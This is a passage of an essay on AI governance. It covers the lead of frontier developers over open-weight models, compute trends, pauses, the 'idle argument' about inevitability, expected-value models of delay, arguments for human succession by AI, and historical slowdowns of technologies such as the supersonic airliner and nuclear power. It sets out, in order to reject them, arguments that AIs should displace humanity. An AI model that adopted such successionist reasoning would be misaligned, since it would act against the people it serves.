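The leading AI developers have a lead of only months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) compared the best closed models on public sale with open-weight models, which anyone can run by downloading their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. The gap may be wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

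A company that paused alone for half a year would therefore risk falling behind a model that anyone can download. That supports the argument from rivalry. But if a rival catches up in three months, a lead is worth less, and so is the prize of 4 for racing alone, which weakens the argument. The exception would be a lead that widens by itself, for instance because the leader's AI speeds up its own research.

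Both readings depend on the followers keeping up their pace if the leaders stopped. The followers might slow down, because they learn from the leaders' products and published methods. The real gap may also be wider than three months, since the leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released.

Computing power gives a clearer picture of momentum. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a government that waited two years to limit chip sales would face a trade about six times as large, with many more investors and customers to object. But the growth rate is not fixed. It was about sixfold a year in 2023 and has since fallen by more than half without any treaty.

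Computing power is also concentrated in places that are hard to hide. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, nearly as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Satellite images can show a building of that size, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need some access inside. Developers could also try to spread a secret project over many smaller sites. But the chance of detecting the largest projects looks well above zero, and a one-third chance was enough in the game.

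It also matters how quickly a lead in AI turns into wealth or military power. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations change. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 offers some support. France had at least as many tanks but lost within six weeks, partly because the German army had organised itself to use its tanks better.

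If this argument is right, a country that gets a new model three months late loses little, because its companies and ministries would have needed years to make full use of it. The argument is weakest for tasks that AI can do without much reorganisation, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, so a government may reasonably worry more about a three-month delay there than in accountancy.

### What a rival can force

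A country in the lead can slow down by about as much as its lead without falling behind. How long the lead lasts depends on whether the delays add up. If a law made developers wait two weeks for safety tests before each release but let them keep working on the next model, their products would always be two weeks late, and the delay wouldn't grow. A law that slowed the research itself by 10% would set them back about five weeks in the first year and use up a three-month lead in two and a half years. After that, the leader would need its rivals to slow down too.

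A joint slowdown in AI development requires less trust than a joint refusal to develop it, because if one state cheats during a six-month pause, its rival loses months rather than the whole contest. A slowdown can also serve as a trial run for inspectors.

Competition between countries is a much weaker obstacle to steering AI than to stopping it. A rule puts a country at a disadvantage only if it makes the country weaker, and many rules don't. A ban on AI companions for young children would not weaken an army. Other rules might make a country stronger, such as a requirement that developers protect their models against theft, or that military AI obey an order to stop. Rules that make AI safer but less useful are more difficult, because each government will want the others to adopt them first. Politicians who cite China as a reason to reject regulation in general are applying an argument about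 these difficult cases to every other rule.

Competition matters most for the option of refusing to build superintelligence. One country can refuse, but it can't stop others from building it, and it may suffer if a rival succeeds. Prevention would require every capable state to hold back, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller projects as chips and methods improved. Bostrom's point about tiny efforts implies that this monitoring would have to be permanent. A ban that begins with a few giant data centres might, decades later, have to cover equipment that a university could afford. Governments could make monitoring easier by limiting progress in the chips themselves, but they would then give up much more than superintelligence.

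## Whether inevitability or progress is a reason to stand aside

If monitoring fails or no government attempts it, and superintelligence is certain to arrive, governing AI may seem pointless. Greek philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

Cicero's dialogue *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC) gives the standard version. If a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor. If he is fated not to recover, a doctor can't save him. One or the other must be fated, so calling a doctor is pointless. Cicero adds that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as either "he will recover" or "he will not recover" has always been true. This second version is closer to modern talk about AI, which relies on confident forecasts instead of fate.

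The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument that it makes action pointless. Some outcomes, which he called simple, happen whatever anyone does, such as a mortal man's eventual death. Others depend on an action. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he still has to sleep with his wife. If a patient is fated to recover because a doctor treats him, the visit to the doctor is fated too. Chrysippus called such events "co-fated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that a patient's recovery can be certain even though he would have died without treatment.

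Superintelligence will exist only if people pay for it, design it and build the data centres, so even a perfect forecast of its arrival is partly a forecast of what people will decide. If the only reason a ban will never pass is that the legislature keeps rejecting it, the legislature can't sensibly treat that certain failure as a reason to reject it. A single legislator can reason this way about colleagues, and a single country can about its rivals, but legislators or countries deciding together can't.

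The philosopher Carneades thought Chrysippus had conceded too much. If earlier causes settle everything, he argued, they also settle whether the patient calls the doctor, and then nothing is in anyone's power. He held that even the god Apollo couldn't foretell a free act, because its causes don't exist yet. An earthquake is different because someone who knew enough about the rocks could predict it. Forecasts about AI depend both on physical limits, such as how small a transistor can get, and on choices that nobody has made yet, such as whether governments will let companies train larger models.

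Around AD 200 Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle, made the more practical argument that it is safer to believe in choice. If fate settles everything, wrongly believing in choice does no harm, since people were always going to act as they did. If it doesn't, people who wrongly believe in fate will neglect things they could have done. Scholars have often found Alexander unfair to the Stoics, but *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) maintains that one of his versions of the idle argument does succeed against them. His advice is sound and gives a government a reason to look for useful laws, but it doesn't show that any particular law would do more good than harm.

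### Arrival, date, form and terms

Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a particular day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this example "quite inapt" because the date of Socrates' death depended on what he did. Socrates would have died eventually whatever he did, but he could have avoided drinking hemlock in 399 BC.

People who call AI inevitable often don't say by when. Borretti points out that almost anything will happen at some point in humanity's whole future, and suggests attaching a number of years to the claim. A claim about the next ten years needs evidence about that period. Someone may have good reason to think that people won't still be the most intelligent beings in a million years, but it doesn't follow that companies should build superintelligence now, just as nobody concludes from the certainty of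 death that they might as well die today.

Even if the date of superintelligence's arrival were fixed, much would remain open, including whether it accepts correction, whether it feels anything, who owns it, who may switch it off and what everyone else gets from it. The Stoics compared people to a dog tied to a moving cart, which can trot along or be dragged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Chrysippus meant this literally, since it implies that people's decisions affect only how the inevitable happens to them. But the comparison fairly represents the strong form of the inevitability claim, and even the dog has a reason to trot. People also have more influence than the dog, because they are still developing the AI.

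### What certainty does to the value of governing

An example with invented numbers makes this more exact. Suppose that if superintelligence arrives, the chance of an acceptable outcome is 0.6 without new laws and 0.7 with them. The gain from steering is then:

probability of arrival × (0.7 − 0.6)

The laws raise the chance that superintelligence arrives and turns out acceptably by 8 percentage points if arrival is 80% likely, and by 10 points if it is certain. They do more good when arrival is certain, just as sprinklers do more good in a building that is certain to catch fire.

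Refusing works the other way. To value a ban we need a score for a world without superintelligence, so let an acceptable arrival count as 1, an unacceptable one as 0, and a world without superintelligence as 0.9. A ban that cuts the chance of arrival from 80% to 50% is then worth:

0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09

If superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, the ban doesn't make it less likely and has no value. The ban is also less attractive to anyone who places a lower value on a world without superintelligence. If that world scores only 0.5, perhaps because it lacks cures that AI would have found, the same ban does harm, with a value of −0.03. Good laws and the ban are partly substitutes. Once good laws have raised the score of a world with superintelligence from 0.6 to 0.7, the value of the ban falls from 0.09 to 0.06.

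The calculation depends on the laws working equally well in both cases, and they might not. If superintelligence is certain because nobody can restrain its developers, then laws about its form may not restrain them either. Suppose the laws then raise the chance of a good outcome only from 0.60 to 0.62. Steering is worth 0.02, much less than the 0.08 it was worth when arrival was uncertain. So certainty makes steering more valuable only if the laws keep at least four-fifths of their effect under the conditions that make arrival certain. They often keep that much when the cause is rivalry between states, but they would not if anyone could build superintelligence on a home computer.

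Borretti thinks steering is useless for a different reason. He expects people whom nobody needs economically to lose their power and eventually their lives, and he calls talk of laws to prevent this "just shuffling the papers". But he rejects the claim that superintelligence is inevitable and concludes that people must refuse it. Someone who shared his pessimism about laws and also thought superintelligence was certain would have nothing left to try. Few people can be sure enough of both to give up, because even a small chance of success has some value. If arrival is certain, a law with a one in ten chance of raising 0.6 to 0.9 is worth 0.03.

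### What delay is worth

The value of slowing AI down depends on what people do with the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants development to take perhaps a decade, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare". If society doesn't use that time to prepare, the same technology will just arrive later.

The economist Li Gan has worked out how much this matters. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In Gan's model a month's pause reduces danger by about:

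m × A − w

Here A is the remaining danger, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger from another month with existing models. Gan measures danger as a total hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The main scenario uses a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that 18 months of development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, so A starts at 1.386. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.00235, the first month of a pause lowers H by 0.117.

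A twelve-month pause at the start then cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, even if safety research keeps only its usual small share of computing power. If developers also give safety research the computing power that the pause frees, the risk falls to 15%. But if researchers learn nothing during the year, the formula gives a risk of nearly 76%, slightly higher than with no pause, because people have spent an extra year living with the existing models. With safety research at its usual share, a pause that begins after about month 16 does more harm than good, because the current model is dangerous by then and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

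As Gan says, nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the percentages illustrate the argument and aren't estimates. Even so, a law that halts training should probably also specify who will do the safety research and what computers they will use.

Delay also has costs, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to count them for people who are alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now gives more expected years than never launching when:

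(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The figure is so high partly because the formula treats one chance in 35 of living 1,400 years as no worse than a guaranteed 40. Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom adjusts for this in later versions of the model. He also considers waiting, the more realistic alternative, and finds that the best delay is usually between a few months and several years. The delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause just before releasing it, when researchers can study the real system.

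Bostrom's model leaves out everyone who might be born later, and including them would make extinction look much worse. It also implies that older people should be more impatient, since they have less time to wait for a cure. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, finds the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent". Nor does Bostrom's argument help a successionist, because it favours speed on the grounds that superintelligence might keep living people alive, and an AI that replaced them would give them no extra years.

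### From "is" to "ought"

Successionists can drop the appeal to inevitability and argue instead that people should stand aside because the successor would be progress. This argument often has a fault that Hume described in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He complained that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then switch, without explanation, to statements about what ought to be the case.

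The argument that people ought not to resist AI because it is the next stage of evolution assumes that people ought not to resist the next stage of evolution. Few would accept that premise if it were stated explicitly. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria are also a later stage of evolution, and hospitals try hard to stop them. Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics relies on a similar unstated premise.

Facts still matter to morality if Hume is right. If AIs would be happier than people, and everyone ought to produce as much happiness as possible, there may be a case for building them. But that case depends on happiness, and it would be just as strong if AI had nothing to do with evolution.

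Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, in the section "Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason", Hume discusses a case close to succession. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows until it overtops and destroys the parent tree. Hume says the sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer does to the parent he kills, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked. So the relation alone can't make the murder wrong. This is a problem for Sutton, who invites people to regard AIs as their offspring, because being someone's offspring doesn't make it acceptable to displace them. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks that calling the displacement "parricide" is enough to show it is wrong. Many readers will say that the murderer, unlike the sapling, knows what he is doing. Hume thought this only gave the same relation a different cause. But if those readers are right, we have to ask what AIs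 and their developers know and intend, which we can't learn from any theory of evolutionary stages.

The writer David Shapiro used to believe that AI was humanity's rightful successor. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he still expects machines to surpass people at practically everything that matters, but he no longer thinks it follows that they will or should take over. Microscopes already show things too small for the eye to see, and hydraulic machines push harder than hundreds of people, but being better at a task has never given a machine a claim to govern people who are worse at it.

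### Does evolution have a direction?

A successionist might try to bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" by claiming that evolution moves towards better things and that AI continues the movement. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* can give this impression because it numbers the stages of life like software versions. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, can't redesign its body or its behaviour during its lifetime. Life 2.0, which is mostly people, can learn new behaviour, and Life 3.0 will be able to redesign its body too. But biologists disagree about whether evolution tends towards improvement.

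The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution has no inherent tendency toward progress. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he described the strange early animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in Canada, and claimed that if the history of life ran again from the start, nothing like humans would be likely to appear. In *Full House* (1996) he explained why the most complex organisms have nevertheless become more complex, while most living things are still bacteria. Life began about as simple as it can be, so there was room for change in only one direction. He compared this to a drunk staggering at random with a wall on one side. A walker who starts at the wall and takes 100 random steps ends up about 8 steps away on average. After 10,000 steps the average is about 80, although the walker never had any tendency to leave the wall.

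Gould had praised Simon Conway Morris's work on the same fossils, but Conway Morris came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases of convergence, in which separate lines of descent arrive at the same design. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, independently evolved eyes that work like cameras. He argued that evolution has a limited number of good solutions, and that something like human intelligence was bound to be one of them.

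A laboratory experiment gives both Conway Morris and Gould some support. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve separate populations of the same bacterium. All twelve came to grow faster and have larger cells, as Conway Morris might have expected. But after about 31,000 generations, only one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When Lenski's team restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in samples taken after generation 20,000. Some earlier accident had apparently made it possible, as Gould would have expected.

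If Gould is right, evolution doesn't progress toward higher forms, so AI can't be the highest. If Conway Morris is right, evolution tends to produce intelligence, but it has also produced venom many times, so a trait can evolve repeatedly without being good. In either case, Borretti adds, the trends that people extend to a machine successor also fit futures in which people improve their own bodies or upload their minds, and these futures can't all be humanity's destiny.

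### Huxley against the cosmic process

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, argued in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that people can't learn how to live from trends in evolution, even real ones. He traced the confusion to the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" means best suited to the conditions, but it sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

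He also rejected the argument that evolution supports morality because it produced our moral feelings, pointing out that it produced our immoral feelings too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said. In his view, societies improve by replacing the struggle for existence with mutual help, which aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He concluded that ethical progress depends on fighting what he called the cosmic process, rather than imitating it or running away from it.

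The critic Leslie Stephen replied within months in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, where he feared that humanity would lose if it fought the universe. That is a fair worry about whether a law can work, but it is no reason to want humanity to lose.

In his own *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), the philosopher John Dewey questioned whether civilisation and nature were opposed. Huxley had compared civilisation to a garden that people defend against nature. Dewey observed that a gardener also uses sunlight, soil and rain, so gardening is one part of nature acting on another. What counts as fit for human beings also depends on their society, including its laws and ideals. Dewey's version seems better than Huxley's because it doesn't require people to stand outside nature to change it. On his view, a government that regulates AI is taking part in evolution rather than opposing it.

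### Spencer, Sumner and Ward

Huxley's lecture attacked the "fanatical individualism of our time", and the best-known individualist was the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who had coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864. In *The Man Versus the State* (1884), Spencer opposed state schooling, public housing and much factory regulation, partly because he thought they interfered with the slow process by which people and societies adapt. In his 1894 essay *The Absurd Effort to Make the World Over*, the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner argued that industrial society had grown out of forces that nobody could redirect, and he mocked reformers who sat down with slate and pencil to plan a new society. The same argument could be made about AI with few changes. Sumner was consistent in his views, and also opposed the tariffs that protected American manufacturers and his country's war with Spain.

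Lester Ward, who studied fossil plants for the US government and later became the first president of the American Sociological Society, used evolution to argue for reform. In *Dynamic Sociology* (1883) and later essays, he pointed out that nature is extremely wasteful, since most seeds and eggs die. Farmers get better crops by weeding and spacing out the plants so that they don't compete. He argued that the human mind also evolved, and that its great advantage is the ability to plan ahead, so a society that plans is using the best product of evolution. Ward wanted free education for everyone and a government that used social science.

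These men drew opposite policies from much the same biology, which suggests their politics came largely from somewhere else. The dates support this for Spencer, who argued for a minimal state in letters to a newspaper in 1842, years before he published anything on evolution. Evolutionary ideas also appealed to people who wanted a much more intrusive state. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists persuaded more than thirty American states to pass compulsory sterilisation laws, under which doctors sterilised over 60,000 people.

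Historians disagree about how much such ideas influenced policy. Richard Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944) presented them as an important support for the unregulated capitalism of the late nineteenth century. But in a 1959 article, Irvin Wyllie examined what American businessmen of the period had said and found that few of them mentioned Darwin. They usually credited their success to hard work and good character. Andrew Carnegie, who called himself Spencer's disciple, was an exception. Robert Bannister went further in 1979 and argued that "social Darwinism" was mostly an insult that reformers used against their opponents.

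A 1905 court case shows how easy it is to overrate the theory's influence. The Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to sixty hours' work a week. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that the Constitution "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", and people have quoted him ever since as proof of Spencer's influence. But the majority relied on freedom of contract and never mentioned Spencer. Holmes later wrote the Court's 1927 opinion upholding compulsory sterilisation.

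### The charge of speciesism

When Page called Musk a "specieist" at the birthday party, he was using a term from a serious debate. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer's principle is that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If two beings suffer the same pain, it is equally bad for both, and the species of the sufferer matters no more than the race. A careful successionist could build on this as follows:

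1. What matters morally about a being is what it can experience and want, whatever its body is made of.
2. Future AIs could have richer experiences than people, and there could be far more of them.
3. A future that contains more good experience is better.
4. People who keep the future for humanity just because it is human therefore make it worse, out of prejudice.

The first step is convincing. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced a friend's brain cells with chips that did the same job, and the friend went on thinking and feeling as before. It would be monstrous to decide at some point that the friend's pain no longer mattered. Nobody can rule out the second step either.

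The third step goes well beyond Singer's principle. Equal consideration protects people as well as AIs, and it gives happier beings no right to displace less happy ones. To justify replacement, a successionist has to treat living beings as containers for good experiences, replaceable by any that would hold more. Suppose 8 billion people each have a welfare of 10, and 80 billion AIs would each have a welfare of 20. The totals are 80 billion and 1,600 billion, so someone who cares only about the total would accept the death of every person in exchange for the AIs. Many philosophers take examples like this as a reason to reject the view. Even on this view, the total would be higher, at 1,680 billion, if the people stayed alongside the AIs. The case for removing them works only if they use up resources that would otherwise make the AIs even better off.

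Another reply is that people may favour their own kind. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and kindly aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humanity. He thought the right question for a human who agreed with them was, "Which side are you on?" Parents give more to their own children than to strangers' children without believing that strangers' children matter less, and people might favour humanity in the same way.

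Racists have also appealed to their own kind, so this reply needs limits. It can justify people keeping their home and looking after their own future, but not torturing outsiders or denying that they feel pain. It also justifies concern for our grandchildren better than concern for the species as a whole, since humans ten thousand years from now may be as strange to us as any AI. And it would entitle AIs to favour AIs, which is a good reason to agree on rules before they become stronger than us.

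An appeal to consent avoids some of these problems. Even if replacement were an improvement, a few companies would have no right to impose it on everyone else. Shapiro asks what would give anyone the authority to declare humanity inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and he doubts that even a sizeable minority would agree to step aside.

A successionist can answer that moral progress has often gone ahead without the consent of those in power. Abolitionists, for example, didn't wait for slave owners to agree. But enslaved people already existed and were being wronged, whereas nobody wrongs an AI by not building it. This defence will be weaker once there are AIs that can suffer. They would have a claim to decent treatment and perhaps to some say in how people use them, though it is hard to see how they would gain a right to rule. Anyone who wants to avoid a conflict between the claims of these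 AIs and our own has a reason to stop companies from creating them before the law is ready.

It is also uncertain whether AIs will have any experiences of value, and by itself this may not stop a determined gambler. Let the human future count as 1, a future of happy AIs as 3 and a future of AIs that feel nothing as 0. If the chance that AIs can be happy is 50%, replacing people now has an expected value of 1.5, which is better than 1. But there is a third option, which is to find out first and replace people only if the answer is yes:

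0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Waiting is worth 0.5 more than acting now because it saves the human future if the AIs turn out not to be conscious. At 90% confidence that they are conscious, the advantage shrinks to 0.1, so waiting is still better if the delay loses less value than that. The advantage disappears if no test for consciousness is ever possible. But AIs that can be happy can presumably also be miserable. If a conscious AI future is as likely to be worth −3 as 3, the expected value of replacing people now falls to zero.

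Much of the case for governing AI doesn't depend on whether AI systems are self-aware. After a speech, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was asked whether it mattered to his argument that they might be. He replied that it didn't matter at all for his policy ideas, because something complex is going on inside these systems that nobody can fully explain or predict (Clark, 2025, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*). If they turn out to have experiences, governments will have a further reason to act, since a company could make a million copies of a mind that is suffering.

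## Civilian technologies that were stopped, slowed or redirected

Two writers have collected cases in which people seem to have held back a technology that looked unstoppable. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes a few dozen in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet plan for a national computer network. He also keeps a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more investigation. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking and human cloning.

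Maas points out that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the machines nobody built. But a list of rejected technologies can't show how often technologies are rejected, just as Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions couldn't show how common those were. Some entries are also doubtful. Maas says electric cars lost out in early twentieth-century America because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Those views may have contributed, but electric cars also had heavy batteries that were slow to charge, and by the mid-1920s a new Ford Model T cost less than $300.

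Maas says many of these technologies looked inevitable at the time. Giving up a technology that nobody expected proves little, so a case should count only if well-placed people had predicted the technology. The supersonic airliner, genetic engineering and human cloning pass this test. Nuclear power passes it a little less clearly, and mirror bacteria fail it.

### The supersonic airliner

In September 1969 President Nixon said that supersonic airliners were going to be built, and that the only question was whether the world would fly in American ones or somebody else's. Few people in aviation disagreed. Britain and France had been working on Concorde since 1962, and the Soviet Union had already flown a rival. The Federal Aviation Administration expected airlines to buy about 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing put the cockpit of its 747 above the main deck to leave room for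 a cargo door in the nose, partly because it thought passengers would soon switch to supersonic planes.

Boeing was designing an American supersonic airliner, and the government had agreed to pay most of the cost of the prototypes. Opposition began with the noise. An aircraft creates a shock wave the whole time it flies faster than sound, and everyone it passes over hears a bang. In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of the noise by having military jets make more than 1,200 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

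William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and environmental groups joined the campaign. Senator William Proxmire opposed the federal subsidy for developing an American supersonic airliner, as did economists who usually disagreed with each other, such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. In March 1971 the House voted to end the funding, and the Senate followed by 51 votes to 46. Two years later the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land.

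Congress had only refused to fund Boeing's supersonic airliner. Boeing could have continued with its own money but chose not to, and Concorde's record suggests that this was wise. British Airways and Air France flew a total of fourteen Concordes from 1976 to 2003, and the British and French governments never recovered their development costs. The Soviet supersonic airliner carried passengers for about seven months. The United States lost Nixon's race to build a supersonic airliner but hardly suffered for it, since Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its slower 747s.

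Cost was therefore the main reason the project ended, and public opposition affected the timing of the United States' refusal to fund it in 1971. The ban on supersonic flight over land came last but had the longest effect. For half a century it kept these flights over the sea, which made a poor business worse and gave engineers a reason to look for designs with a much softer boom. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The United States may end up with a quieter supersonic aircraft as a result.

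### Nuclear power in America

Officials more often called nuclear power necessary than inevitable, but they planned as if it were both. Gielecki and Hewlett write in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that people in the early 1950s saw it as the only long-term way to avoid energy shortages and dependence on imported oil. They also feared losing a race to the Soviet Union. In a 1953 speech, Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, warned that "power hungry countries" would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race" (quoted in Walker 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*).

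The forecasts grew with the industry. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that in 1962 the commission thought reactors could supply up to two-thirds of American electricity by 2000, though it admitted this was optimistic. An article reprinted as Scientific American's *Nuclear Power Will Replace Oil By 2030* (1967) expected fission to meet about 85% of electricity demand by that date. In 1972 the commission forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor has a capacity of about a gigawatt, so this forecast is consistent with the figure of 1,000 plants that Nader's *Atomic Energy* attributes to the industry and the government. In 1994 the country had 99 gigawatts, from about 109 reactors.

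The boom behind these forecasts began in 1963, when General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete nuclear plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to start a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But utilities did start buying, ordering 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. By the time Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the commission had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, although nobody had experience running reactors that large.

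American utilities ordered their last nuclear reactor of the century in 1978, and no reactor they ordered after 1973 was finished. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, so it can't have started the decline in orders.

Grace counts nuclear energy among the technologies that people slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. Jeffrey Heninger's case study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), supports this. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger mainly blames safety rules that kept getting stricter, sometimes while a plant was half built. A 1971 court ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland added to the delay. It required the Atomic Energy Commission to consider all environmental harms, not just radiation, which helped create a large backlog of licences.

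The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study for Congress, attributes the nuclear industry's difficulties to uncertain demand, very high building costs and operating problems, as well as regulation and public opposition. Demand for electricity had grown slowly since the early 1970s, and in 1982 it fell. Some utilities had built reactors at an acceptable cost and run them safely, while others had underestimated how hard the technology was to manage.

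Grace is about half right. Public fear slowed nuclear power mainly by making it more expensive, at a time when utilities needed fewer power stations of any kind. The result was a severe slowdown, but nobody decided that America should stop at about a hundred reactors.

### Austria's unused reactor

Austria has never had a working nuclear power plant, although it built its first at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. According to *Before the referendum*, a history on the plant's website, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's government, the trade unions, industry and the chamber of commerce all supported the project. The company that built the plant treated the plant's future as settled. Its television advertisement, quoted in House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, told viewers that Austria's nuclear power plants kept their electricity uninterrupted.

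Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant was complete and had its permits by the summer of 1978. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE recalls in *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP* that the most powerful argument for switching it on was "We can't waste all that money!" Kreisky called a referendum because he expected to win it. *The year 1978* records that on 5 November 1,606,308 people voted against the plant and 1,576,839 for it, a margin of less than one percentage point. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

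In December 1978 Austria's parliament banned nuclear power, the first such national law in the world according to Nuclear Monitor's *The unique features about Austria 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998). Kreisky and his successors still looked for ways to start the country's nuclear plant. House of Austrian History says that the Chernobyl disaster ended these plans in 1986. But according to *After the referendum*, the owners had already secretly agreed in March 1985 to liquidate the company. By then the plant had cost 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion.

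Austria's ban on nuclear power has now lasted 48 years. Public opposition and law were almost entirely responsible, even though financial incentives favoured nuclear power. But Austria could forgo it fairly easily because its mountains provide a lot of hydroelectricity. It also built a coal-fired plant near Zwentendorf and bought electricity from neighbours that had reactors. The ban did not stop France from making about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

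Success has also made Austria's decision against nuclear power look easier than it was. *Embracing the “atomic future” in post-World War II Austria*, a study of the country's early nuclear plans, finds that Austria's anti-nuclear reputation has made people forget its earlier optimism about nuclear power, which lasted into the 1970s. People who know only present-day Austria could easily assume that it never wanted reactors. Maas warns about this kind of error, in which a refusal succeeds so well that people no longer recognize it as a refusal.

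Nuclear power may be returning in America, partly because of AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the new interest to technology companies' need for electricity, but notes that delays and cost overruns ended earlier hopes. Subsidies from 2005 led developers to start building four reactors. AIER (2026) reports that they abandoned two and finished the others late and far over budget, in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered a reform of the nuclear regulator. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that weakening regulation for the sake of AI could expose people to more radiation. Local opposition could also return. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) argues that communities won't accept plants if they have to bear all the risks.

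### Recombinant DNA

Marshall Nirenberg, who helped decipher the genetic code, predicted genetic engineering in a 1967 *Science* article. He had little doubt that researchers would learn to program cells with artificial genetic messages, and guessed it would take 25 years, or as few as five for bacteria if scientists tried hard. He also thought people should not program their own cells until they were wise enough to do it well.

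In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources) into a bacterium, which copied it along with its own. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) calls the letter a first in the history of science and compares it with the 2023 letter that asked for a pause in AI.

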